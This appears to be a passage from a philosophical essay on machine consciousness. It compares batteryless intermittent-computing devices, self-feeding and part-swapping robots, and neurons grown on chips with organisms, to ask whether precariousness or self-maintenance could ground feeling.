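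A laptop also regulates its temperature, yet few people think it feels hot. A functionalist can answer that feelings do much more than throttling does. An animal has to weigh hunger against thirst, pain and fear, and the result affects what it attends to, what it learns and what it does next. A robot that weighed its needs like this would be a far better candidate for having feelings than a chip that only changes its clock speed. It would matter little whether the robot's processor used spikes, unless spikes helped it weigh those needs.

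Seth answers that regulation in an animal continues down to single cells, while in a robot it stops at parts such as the battery. This difference is real, but it defeats the functionalist's argument only if the regulation inside cells contributes to feeling, which the functionalist denies in the first premise.

The functionalist also has to decide whether the needs must be real. Seth points out that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body in a virtual environment should be enough too. Simulated hunger would then do, and real homeostasis would be unnecessary. Someone who thinks that real needs matter but self-production doesn't has to explain why only the needs matter.

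Evidence from people suggests that a feeling can follow a signal even when the signal is wrong. People born without working leptin, the hormone that reflects the body's fat reserves, are intensely hungry even when they have plenty of fat. Leptin injections reduce their hunger before they lose much weight. Their hunger depends on the signal rather than the reserve, much as the vacuum cleaner's return to its dock depends on its estimate of the charge. This helps the functionalist, because it shows that a particular feeling of need can occur without that need. A defender of a metabolic view can reply that these people still have living bodies with many other needs, so the case does not show that something that had never needed food could feel hungry.

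## Batteryless devices and the difference between losing power and dying

Grey Walter's robot tortoises returned to their hutch before their batteries ran flat. Some newer devices have no battery. They collect a little energy from light, movement or radio waves, work for a moment, lose power and start again, in some cases ten times a second. Engineers call this intermittent computing. Energy is very scarce for these devices, so anyone who thinks scarcity matters to consciousness has to explain how the devices' power failures differ from death.

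### From harvester to power failure

According to *Revisiting DNN Training for Intermittently-Powered Energy-Harvesting Micro-Computers* (2024), a typical device has five parts: a harvester such as a solar panel, a circuit that conditions the harvester's output, a voltage regulator, a capacitor that stores energy, and a small computer. The harvester usually supplies less power than the computer needs, so the device works in cycles:

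1. The harvester charges the capacitor while the computer is off.
2. At a set turn-on voltage, a switch connects the computer.
3. The computer works, draining the capacitor faster than the harvester can refill it.
4. At a lower turn-off voltage, the computer stops. Its volatile memory, the fast kind that needs constant power, loses its contents.
5. The capacitor recharges, and the computer starts up again.

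A capacitor C at voltage V holds ½ × C × V² joules. One of 100 microfarads (millionths of a farad) that falls from 3.0 to 1.8 volts therefore releases

½ × 0.0001 × (3.0² − 1.8²) = 0.000288 joules, or 288 microjoules.

Another 162 microjoules stay in the capacitor at a voltage too low to use. *Intelligence Beyond the Edge* (Gobieski, Lucia and Beckmann, 2018) gives the typical operating power of such a device as about 1 milliwatt. At that power, the 288 usable microjoules last about 0.29 seconds. A harvester that supplies 0.1 milliwatts then needs about 2.9 seconds to replace them, so the device is off for roughly nine tenths of the time.

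### Saving work before the power fails

Many programs take longer to run than one burst of power lasts. Ransford, Sorber and Fu (2011) studied this problem in *Mementos* using the WISP, a batteryless computer that runs on radio waves from a tag reader. Its capacitor stores about 100 microjoules, whereas the two AA batteries in a comparable sensor hold over 20,000 joules. The WISP can lose power every tenth of a second, and a long program that restarts from the beginning each time may never finish.

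Mementos uses checkpoints, which are copies of a program's current state saved in non-volatile memory, the kind that keeps its contents without power. It adds small tests to the program, for example at the end of each pass through a loop, to measure the capacitor's voltage. If the voltage is too low, the program saves a checkpoint with its working data and its place in the code. After the next restart, it loads the checkpoint and continues from there.

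The program has to begin copying while it still has enough energy to finish. In one example, the processor draws 238 microamperes, takes 17.5 milliseconds to write a checkpoint and cannot write below 2.2 volts. During that time, the WISP's 10-microfarad capacitor would lose

0.000238 × 0.0175 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.42 volts,

so the program has to start copying by the time the voltage falls to 2.62. Mementos writes an end marker last. If the power fails too soon, the marker is missing, and after the restart Mementos ignores the damaged copy and looks for a complete one.

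A device could avoid copying by keeping all its data in non-volatile memory, but *DiCA* (2023) points out that this takes more energy, because that memory is slower to access. DiCA instead tracks which blocks of memory have changed and copies only those.

Other systems divide a program into tasks and restart any interrupted task from its beginning. Restarting can cause errors. Suppose a task adds one to a count of passing cars. It reads 7 and writes 8, but the device loses power before the task ends. When the task runs again, it reads 8 and writes 9, although only one car has passed. Task-based systems prevent this by keeping a task's changes separate until the task is complete. A task that needs more energy than the capacitor can supply will still never finish.

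### Neural networks on harvested power

Gobieski and colleagues were the first to fully demonstrate neural networks running on harvested energy. They placed a small processor and a radio harvester one metre from a 3-watt transmitter. A neural network repeats a few operations thousands of times, so their software, SONIC, keeps a count of the repetitions in non-volatile memory and makes each step safe to repeat. After an outage, it resumes at the step it had reached. Across three networks, SONIC used 6.9 times less energy than an earlier task-based system. A second version, TAILS, also used the processor's built-in accelerator and consumed 12.2 times less energy than the earlier system.

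Running the neural network on the device can save far more energy than it uses. By one estimate, a solar-powered sensor would take over an hour to send one tiny image by long-range radio, and would spend most of that time recharging. SONIC can classify such an image in ten seconds. A batteryless camera that watches for hedgehogs should therefore recognise them itself and use its radio only when it finds one.

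*Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers* (Schubert, Kasper and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to training, so that a device could keep learning after installation. The method saves a checkpoint between the layers of a network, so each layer has to run on one charge of the capacitor. A network that uses less energy overall can therefore be the worse choice. With the 100-microfarad capacitor, a network of ten layers that use 100 microjoules each could finish over several bursts, but one that used 500 microjoules in total, with 400 of them in a single layer, would never finish.

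Schubert and colleagues built a model that predicts the energy each layer of a neural network will use, with an average error of about 17 per cent. They used it to search for a network to detect faulty machine bearings. By accepting a slightly less accurate network, they cut the predicted energy by 94 per cent overall and by 98 per cent in the most demanding layer. The smaller network still identified every faulty sample in the test.

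Spiking networks have more to save in a checkpoint because their neurons carry a voltage from one time step to the next. According to Qazi, Njor and colleagues (2025) in *Intermittent Neuromorphic Wearable Systems*, a checkpoint for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons must include each neuron's voltage, and a more detailed neuron model also requires the currents at its synapses. Depending on when the power fails, the checkpoint may also have to include spikes on their way to the next layer and the output spikes produced so far.

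Their example network recognised 12 hand gestures from muscle signals with about 70 per cent accuracy. They calculated that it would use about 503 microjoules per gesture, more than the 100-microfarad capacitor can supply in one burst. Checkpoints would use little extra energy but add a noticeable delay. These are estimates from published hardware figures, so they show that the idea is plausible but not how well a finished device would work.

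*EdgeSpike* (2026) reports a seven-month outdoor test of spiking networks on 64 low-power sensor nodes attached to a concrete railway viaduct, as part of an effort to make sensors last for years on coin cells or harvested energy. Mottola (2025), in *Intermittent TinyML*, describes research that saves energy by accepting some faults in non-volatile memory, an approach that might suit very small satellites. Neural networks can often tolerate such faults, as the solar-powered memristor network did in dim light.

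### A Game Boy without a battery

In *Battery-Free Game Boy*, de Winkel, Kortbeek and colleagues (2020) describe a handheld console that plays original Nintendo games on energy from solar panels and the player's button presses. It uses 11.5 milliwatts on average. In daylight the panels supplied 10.14 milliwatts, and each press added at least 0.66 millijoules. Ignoring losses, a player who pressed three times a second would raise the supply to about 12.1 milliwatts, just enough to keep the game going. In shade the panels supplied 8.33 milliwatts, which the same rate of pressing would raise to only about 10.3.

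The tests roughly matched these figures. In daylight, a game of *Tetris* ran for ten seconds or more at a time, with gaps of less than a second. In shade, it ran for about 3.5 seconds, with gaps of more than a second. To encourage players to supply more energy, the console ignores a button held for longer than 0.3 seconds.

Just before each outage, the console saves everything it needs to resume, copying only the parts of the game's memory that have changed. A character who was mid-jump when the power failed finishes the jump when power returns. De Winkel and colleagues say that the console continues "as if no power failure had occurred".

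### Adapting to scarcity

Batteryless devices can have real feedback between their stored energy and their computation. Given the same program and input, a device keeps computing when its capacitor is full but saves its work and stops when the capacitor is nearly empty. Computing in turn drains the capacitor.

A device can also adapt more gradually by choosing tasks according to its stored energy. Suppose a sensor with the 100-microfarad capacitor needs 50 microjoules to measure the temperature, 150 to classify a sound and 250 to send a message. At 2.2 volts it can use 80 microjoules before it falls to 1.8 volts, so it can only measure the temperature. At 2.6 volts it has 176 microjoules and can classify a sound, and at 3.0 volts it can send a message. Dewdrop, a scheduler that Michael Buettner and colleagues published in 2011, similarly adjusts how much energy a device collects before it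 starts a task.

Coala, a system by Majid, Delle Donne and Maeng, varies how often a program saves its progress. It runs several tasks between saves when energy is plentiful and can save partway through a task when energy is short. This made programs run up to 54 per cent faster than they did on a leading earlier system and let some programs finish that otherwise could not.

Spiking networks could adapt to low power by raising their firing thresholds. In *Adaptive Spiking with Plasticity for Energy Aware Neuromorphic Systems*, Calle-Ortiz, Guan and colleagues (2025) found that doing this in an ordinary trained network reduced the number of spikes but also made the network much less accurate. They therefore varied the thresholds at random during training, so that the network learned to work over a range of them. A wearable device could then raise its thresholds as its battery ran down, much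 as K-ATP channels make a neuron fire less when it is short of ATP.

Energy scarcity therefore already affects what some of these devices do from moment to moment. If low energy use and energy feedback were enough for consciousness, a cheap temperature sensor would be a candidate. Metabolic views have further requirements, which in several cases include precariousness.

### What an outage destroys

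The battery-free Game Boy should be able to spend a year in a dark drawer and resume the same game of *Tetris* once it is back in the light. Its screen, processor and saved game do not need power to stay intact. A chip usually lasts longer switched off, because it wears out mainly through use. A warm neuron without fuel, by contrast, begins to break down within minutes.

A program without checkpoints is much more fragile, because the voltages in its volatile memory fade when the power stops and whatever it had computed is lost. This pattern of voltages is arguably precarious, since it depends on continued activity. But precariousness of this kind is very common. An unsaved letter on a desktop computer has it too, and few people would think that the letter or the word processor had anything at stake.

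Most research on intermittent computing aims to remove this fragility so that outages matter less. Vito Kortbeek, who worked on the Game Boy, also helped build a system that lets hobbyists run ordinary Python programs without a battery. "We wanted to make it totally invisible for the final user", he said in Northwestern University's *Now everyone can build battery free electronic devices* (2021).

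Ransford and colleagues call the time between a restart and the next power failure a "lifecycle", and aim to spread one program over many lifecycles. Most animals die if their energy supply is interrupted for long enough. But some organisms can stop and restart their metabolism, which makes it harder to say what separates an outage from death.

### Organisms that pause

Tardigrades are animals about half a millimetre long that often live in moss. When the moss dries out slowly, a tardigrade curls up, loses nearly all its water and slows its metabolism until it is too low to measure. Water can revive it years later. Many species survive only if they dry slowly, because they first have to make molecules that protect their cells. They make these molecules while they still have the energy, much as Mementos writes a checkpoint before the voltage falls too far.

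Fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where chemical reactions practically stop. Some embryos have developed into healthy babies after about thirty years in storage. Unlike a dried tardigrade, a frozen embryo needs people to keep it cold. If the tank warms up, the embryo dies unless someone thaws it properly.

Neither case shows that consciousness can survive a pause, because early embryos are almost certainly not conscious and nobody knows whether tardigrades are. Surgical patients provide better evidence. To repair the large artery above the heart, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation. Electrodes on the scalp then detect no activity, yet most patients later wake with their memories and personality intact. The brain's structure preserves what the patient knew, as a checkpoint preserves a program's state.

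At about 18°C, the cooled brain still needs roughly a fifth of its usual energy. If damage normally begins after about five minutes without blood, it should begin after about 25 minutes at this lower demand. That is close to the usual surgical limit of half an hour without a separate blood supply to the brain. The patient is still dying, but slowly enough for the surgeons to restart the circulation in time.

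Learned behaviour can survive an even more complete pause in a simpler animal, the nematode worm. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that worms trained to respond to a smell still did so after being frozen and thawed. No one has done this with a whole mammal.

| System | How long it can stay stopped | What happens when it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Program without checkpoints | Seconds at most | It begins again |
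| Batteryless device with a checkpoint | Years | It continues from the saved point |
| Human brain at normal temperature | A few minutes | It recovers fully only if blood returns quickly |
| Human brain at about 18°C | About half an hour | It usually recovers |
| Dried tardigrade | Years | It repairs damage and becomes active |
| Frozen human embryo | Decades | It can resume growing |

### Reversibility, decay and repair

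A dried tardigrade can stop and start again, as a machine can, and so can a person if the stop is short. These cases rule out the simplest way to separate losing power from dying, which is to say that only a machine can restart. Boden made a similar point about the frozen spore.

A defender of the metabolic view can accept this by requiring a system to be precarious only while it is conscious. The dried tardigrade and the cooled patient are then consistent with the view, because neither is likely to be conscious during the pause. An active tardigrade still has to feed, and a patient at normal temperature still has to breathe.

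Suppose a hospital had a machine that could freeze anyone instantly and revive them unharmed. As long as the machine worked, a woman sitting awake beside it would no longer die if her heart stopped. Her organisation would not be permanently lost, so by the strict definition she would no longer be precarious. Yet it is very hard to believe that switching the machine on would change her experience, since it would change nothing in her body or brain.

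A defender could reply that precariousness concerns what would happen without outside help. That answers the hospital case, but not the case of an animal that could freeze itself as quickly. Such an animal might be as conscious as any other, even though it could safely stop at any moment. It seems better to treat precariousness as a matter of degree that depends on the threat and on how long the system has to respond. A tardigrade, for example, copes easily with slow drying but badly with prolonged heat.

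Decay does not clearly separate organisms from machines either, because both decay. A dried tardigrade's DNA gradually breaks, and the charge or polarisation that stores a bit in non-volatile memory gradually weakens. Both can last for years. An active cell decays much faster than a chip, but that difference seems a weak reason to say that only one of them could be conscious. A chip whose parts fell apart within a week would have no better claim to experience than a durable one.

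The clearest difference is that organisms repair their own bodies. When a dried tardigrade takes up water, its cells mend their DNA, replace damaged proteins and resume rebuilding themselves. A cooled patient's cells also resume their upkeep as they warm. When a batteryless device restarts, it may discard a damaged checkpoint and load a good one. This repairs its data, but the device cannot mend a worn capacitor or a cracked solar cell.

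This makes self-maintenance more important than precariousness in distinguishing an organism from a device. An active cell is in danger because it has to keep replacing its parts. If a metabolic view requires only this ongoing replacement, the woman beside the freezing machine still qualifies because her cells keep rebuilding themselves as before, while the batteryless Game Boy doesn't because it never replaces its parts, however often it loses power.

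This answer creates a problem for Jonas and Di Paolo, who wanted precariousness to explain why anything matters to an organism. If self-maintenance explains this instead, and the danger can be removed without changing the woman's experience, they need to explain why rebuilding oneself would matter when failing to do so was no longer fatal.

### A device that erases itself

An engineer could design a machine to destroy itself when its energy ran out, so that it would lose more than power. Some Capcom arcade games from the 1990s worked a little like this. To prevent copying, their circuit boards stored a decryption key in battery-powered memory. When the battery ran down after some years, the key was lost and the game stopped working. Collectors called these "suicide batteries". Hobbyists later found a way to restore the keys.

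A stricter version could run a spiking network on a batteryless chip that holds the only copy of the network's learned connection strengths. When the voltage fell below 2 volts, the chip would use its remaining energy to erase them and burn out a fuse in the processor. As in Hinton's mortal computation, what the network had learned would be lost along with its hardware. Energy would also be scarce, and the device could adapt by dropping tasks as the voltage fell, so it seems to have a stake if precariousness creates one.

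Evolution has given cells ways to destroy themselves. For example, a developing neuron that does not receive enough growth factor activates enzymes that take it apart. Anyone who objects that the danger of destruction in a chip is artificial because an engineer added it would have to explain why its origin matters so much.

A better objection is that an outage endangers the chip only because of one removable part, the eraser. Without it, the chip would run the same network and survive every outage, so it would be a better chip. A neuron without its self-destruct enzymes would still need ATP for its pumps and would still die without it. Freeing the neuron from that need would mean replacing most of its working parts with durable ones.

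Destroying something harms it only if it already had something to lose. Strapping a bomb to a stone does not give the stone an interest in the bomb not going off, and it is not obvious that adding an eraser gives a chip an interest in avoiding erasure. This argument is also a problem for followers of Jonas, since by the same reasoning the natural threat of decay should not give an organism an interest in surviving. They can answer that the interest comes from the organism's work against decay. The self-erasing chip does no such work, since running only uses up the energy that holds off the eraser.

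The engineer could change that by letting the device move towards light when its voltage fell. It would then act to prevent its own destruction, and a functionalist might say it had a stake in its own survival. But if someone secretly disconnected the eraser, the device would still measure the same voltages, drop the same tasks and move towards the same lamp. If its need for light felt like something before, a functionalist should expect it to feel the same afterwards, so the eraser itself would add nothing to the feeling.

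## Machines that feed themselves or rebuild their parts

A chip that moves towards a lamp to avoid erasure gets its own energy, but it doesn't build or repair itself. Engineers have also made machines that each do part of what an organism does with energy: robots that digest food, robots that replace parts of their own bodies, and devices that keep human neurons alive on a chip.

### Robots that digest flies

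The EcoBot project at Bristol Robotics Lab grew out of a robot that hunted slugs. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, the 2000 prototype could find and catch slugs but could not get enough energy from them to keep running. The team then turned to microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and pass some of its electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water.

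EcoBot-I ran on sugar until its waste products poisoned it. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes its successor, EcoBot-II, which had eight fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge. The researchers put one dead fly in each cell. A cell produced only about 20 microwatts on average, so capacitors stored the energy until they reached an upper threshold, then released it to two light sensors, two motors, a thermometer and a radio. The robot moved about 2 centimetres towards a lamp, transmitted the temperature and stopped when the capacitors reached a lower threshold.

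Melhuish and colleagues say that this cycle repeated about every 14 minutes for 12 days. Their totals for the long runs imply a slower average, with 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every 106 minutes, so the robot probably kept up the faster pace for only part of the time. The eight flies contained 701 joules, and the robot's useful output was 9.5 joules:

9.5 ÷ 701 = 1.4 per cent of the energy in the flies

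9.5 joules ÷ 950,400 seconds = 10 microwatts

That is about a fortieth of what the Speck chip's processor draws at rest, so EcoBot-II ran on very little power even though it wasted nearly all its food.

The bacteria used some of the food to maintain themselves, and the robot used the energy it received to move, sense and transmit. It did not catch flies or remove waste, and people moistened its electrodes every day. Melhuish and colleagues adopted Stuart Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent "without the burden of self-reproduction", and they also left out repair. An animal that eats a fly turns some of it into muscle, but none of the material from these flies became part of the robot's motors or wheels.

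### A gut and a broken pump

*EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot of the same name that had an artificial digestion system and could collect its own food and water. It moved along a steel track between a wastewater supply and a tap water supply. An artificial stomach mixed the food, and a pump sent it to 48 fuel cells. Overflow from the upper cells ran into the lower ones and then back to the tank. Once a day, another pump squeezed out the undigested remains, much as a colon does.

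*The Engineer* gives the maximum sustained power of one cell as 50 watts, which must be a misprint for 50 microwatts. The 48 cells together would then supply at most 2.4 milliwatts. For seven days, the robot used this energy to fetch more food, until a pump broke and a person had to intervene.

The review *Microbial fuel cells* calls EcoBot-III the first self-sustainable robot. That is a fair description of its energy supply, as long as people kept the arena stocked. *Energy and metabolism* (2018) describes the relationship between the machine and its microbes as a symbiosis. The machine stops if the microbes stop producing energy, and the microbes rely on the machine to bring food and take away waste.

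EcoBot-III is closer to the partnership between *Carsonella* and its insect than a heart pacemaker is. But the insect builds its tissues from what the bacterium provides, while EcoBot-III's microbes supplied current, which could run the pump but not repair it. If the microbes had died, the robot's plastic and metal would have stayed intact, and someone could have restarted it with fresh sludge.

### Robots built from found parts

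*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) describes robots that grow by picking up parts, which is the half of metabolism that EcoBot-III lacked. To count as "robot metabolism", the process must meet two conditions. The robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

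A Truss Link is a bar that can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. It has a magnet at each end, two motors, a small computer and its own batteries. In the main physical experiment, six loose links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined and then folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two thirds faster.

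A person controlled the links from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. Folding the flat shape into a tetrahedron also required a ledge and an obstacle in the right places. The researchers adjusted these over 37 attempts, and the operator first succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. In another experiment, a finished tetrahedron reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of links to help them fold. Once the researchers had settled on a set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

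The physical successes came from an operator who had practised. To find out what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape needed for folding appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that it would have appeared with more time, and that links could therefore grow even by acting at random. Their results don't show this. With no tetrahedron in 2,000 independent runs, the chance of one forming in a given run is probably below 0.15 per cent (3 ÷ 2,000), but it could be far lower.

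The experiments tested two kinds of repair. In one, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart on landing and joined up again, although several attempts failed. In the other, the tetrahedron replaced a link whose battery had died. Each link is programmed to pull in its magnets and let go when its charge falls too low. The tetrahedron latched on to a new link, dropped the old one, toppled twice to get into position and picked up the new link.

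The robot did not mend or recharge the link it dropped. The replacement came with charged batteries, and the links cannot share power. Assuming the usual 3.7 volts per cell, the two batteries in one link hold about

2 × 3.7 volts × 0.38 ampere-hours × 3,600 = 10,000 joules,

roughly a thousand times what EcoBot-II got out of its flies in 11 days. The energy supply was generous, but the robot had done nothing to produce it.

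In Boden's strongest sense of metabolism, an organism converts outside energy and uses it to build its body. EcoBot-III converted energy with the help of its microbes, and the Truss Link robot built its body in a simple way.

### How much can arrive ready-made

*Self-Concern Across Scales* distinguishes between machines that copy themselves using supplied materials and systems that continuously make their own parts. By this standard, swapping one factory-made link for another is not self-production. But organisms don't make everything from scratch either; people, for example, have to get nine of their amino acids from food. Wyder and colleagues compare their links to the 20 or so amino acids that living things use to build proteins.

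Comparing Truss Links to amino acids understates how much a single link can do. An amino acid cannot pump sodium or split ATP. A cell has to join hundreds of them in the right order to make a protein that can. A Truss Link can crawl, store energy and receive instructions on its own. Joining several links produces new ways of moving, but no link makes a motor or a battery.

A Truss Link robot picking up a link is like a hermit crab moving into an empty shell. The crab replaces part of its protection with something a snail made, but it is an organism because it also builds the claws and muscles it uses to handle the shell. The robot's parts are all like the shell, in that the robot makes none of them.

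A robot that combined the two projects would digest food and could replace a broken pump with one it found. It could outlast EcoBot-III and would partly maintain the equipment that captures its energy. A defender of a metabolic view would then have to say how much repair is required, from replacing parts to making them from simpler materials. Requiring a robot to make every component from raw chemicals would be too strict, since animals could not meet that standard. Requiring it only to fit spare parts seems too lenient, since a printer that could change its own cartridge would qualify. The combined robot would be a borderline case and more informative than another low-power chip.

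### Neurons on life support

Another way to get a self-maintaining part is to use living cells. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, sells the CL1, a device in which human neurons grow on a silicon chip. Electrodes on the chip stimulate the neurons and record their spikes. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* explains that the company can turn cells from a little blood or skin into stem cells, and then into neurons. It gives the number of neurons per unit as about 800,000, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* gives 200,000.

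A nutrient broth feeds the neurons. Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, told New Atlas that the life-support system filters waste, controls temperature, mixes gases and keeps everything circulating, according to Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. The machine does some of the work of the heart, lungs and kidneys. Cortical Labs says it can keep neurons alive for up to six months, and All About Industries reports that some have lasted a year. Many neurons in a person last a lifetime, so the limit probably comes from the neurons' surroundings rather than their ability to repair themselves.

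Only the cells in a CL1 metabolize, and they rebuild themselves as they would in a body. The rest of the device runs on mains electricity and does not need the neurons to keep running. EcoBot-III stopped if its microbes died, whereas the pumps in a CL1 can keep circulating broth around dead neurons. People have to grow the replacements.

The neurons presumably keep their built-in energy feedback too. An engineer could add device-level feedback by making the flow of broth depend on how well the neurons performed a task. They would then have to work for their food, as Dennett thought neurons in the brain do. This would change how the device rations energy, but the cells already maintain themselves without it.

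None of this shows that the neurons in a CL1 are conscious. They lack the richer sensing and acting that Godfrey-Smith looks for, and they don't regulate a body, which Seth's account of emotion requires. Still, someone who holds either view has more reason to take seriously the possibility of consciousness in a dish of neurons than in a spiking chip, however much electricity each uses.

### Twenty-five watts

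Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports that a rack of 20 CL1 units started up in Singapore in August 2026. The company says each unit draws about 25 watts, which happens to match the higher estimate for the whole human brain. At the brain's average of 250 trillionths of a watt per neuron, 800,000 neurons would use

800,000 × 250 × 10⁻¹² = 0.0002 watts.

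On that rough estimate, the device draws about 125,000 times as much power as its neurons use, because it also has to run pumps, heating and electronics. It draws 31 microwatts per neuron, nearly 500 times the figure for IBM's TrueNorth. TrueNorth's neurons are far simpler, so this is not a fair comparison of computing ability, but it shows that a device with real metabolism can use a lot of power.

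IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 800 to 1,000 watts for a complete rack, including life support. Lab Online's *Biological computer could revolutionise medical sciences* gives nearly the same range for a rack of 30 units, so the figure may not describe the 20 units in Singapore. The company's chief executive has said that the system needs less energy than a handheld calculator, which might be true of the neurons alone but cannot be true of a 25-watt device. As IO+ notes, nobody has published benchmarks showing how much useful computing the rack does for the electricity it uses.

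### Computers designed to persist

*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) proposes that artificial intelligence should have to sustain itself. The paper starts from Hinton's idea of a program that cannot be separated from its hardware, and adds that intelligent behaviour is closely linked to surviving in an environment that could destroy the system. A mortal computer would infer what was happening around it, learn, and act in ways that helped it survive.

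The proposal draws on the free energy principle and describes a system's boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of states through which its inside and outside affect each other. A cell's membrane is a natural example. An ordinary chip's input and output pins might also qualify, although the chip does nothing to make or preserve them. Ororbia and Friston's further requirement, operational closure, therefore matters more here. It means the system must assemble and maintain itself, so that its own processes keep it distinct from its surroundings.

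They also argue that mortal computers would save energy. By their figures, moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as the calculations. They give the example of a spiking network on a grid of memristors, which avoids these transfers.

Such a grid could be mortal in Hinton's sense, but it would not maintain itself. The energy saving would be just as large if a technician did all the repairs, and self-repair would increase the grid's energy use. Estimates of the share of its energy that the brain uses for upkeep range from a quarter to a half. If a chip that draws 21 milliwatts for computing used the same share to rebuild itself, its total would rise to between 28 and 42 milliwatts. That might still be less than a conventional computer uses.

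Ororbia and Friston review existing work and propose a theoretical framework to guide future construction. Engineers have built some of the pieces separately, including memristor chips, robots that gather food and robots that swap parts. *Self-Concern Across Scales* notes that self-replicating robots still depend on supplied materials. A computer that produces its own working substrate, which is the central requirement, therefore remains a proposal.

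The table scores each system separately from its living parts where the two differ:

| System | Energy feedback | Self-maintenance | Precariousness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoBot-II | Yes, it waits until its capacitors are charged | Only in the bacteria | Only in the bacteria | About 10 microwatts of useful output |
| EcoBot-III | Yes, and its activity also brings in food | Only in the microbes | Only in the microbes | At most about 2.4 milliwatts from its fuel cells |
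| Truss Link robot | Limited, a link lets go when its battery is low | Partial, it replaces whole links | No, separated links can be recharged and rejoined | About 10,000 joules stored in each link |
| CL1 | Only in the neurons | Only in the neurons | Only in the neurons | About 25 watts |
| Ororbia and Friston's mortal computer | Implied | Required | Required | Unknown |

These scores do not depend on low energy use. If someone replaced the bacteria in EcoBot-II with a small battery that supplied the same 10 microwatts, the robot could creep towards the lamp as before, but it would no longer contain anything that maintained itself. If Cortical Labs cut the power used by the CL1's pumps and electronics to a tenth, the neurons would go on rebuilding themselves at the same rate.
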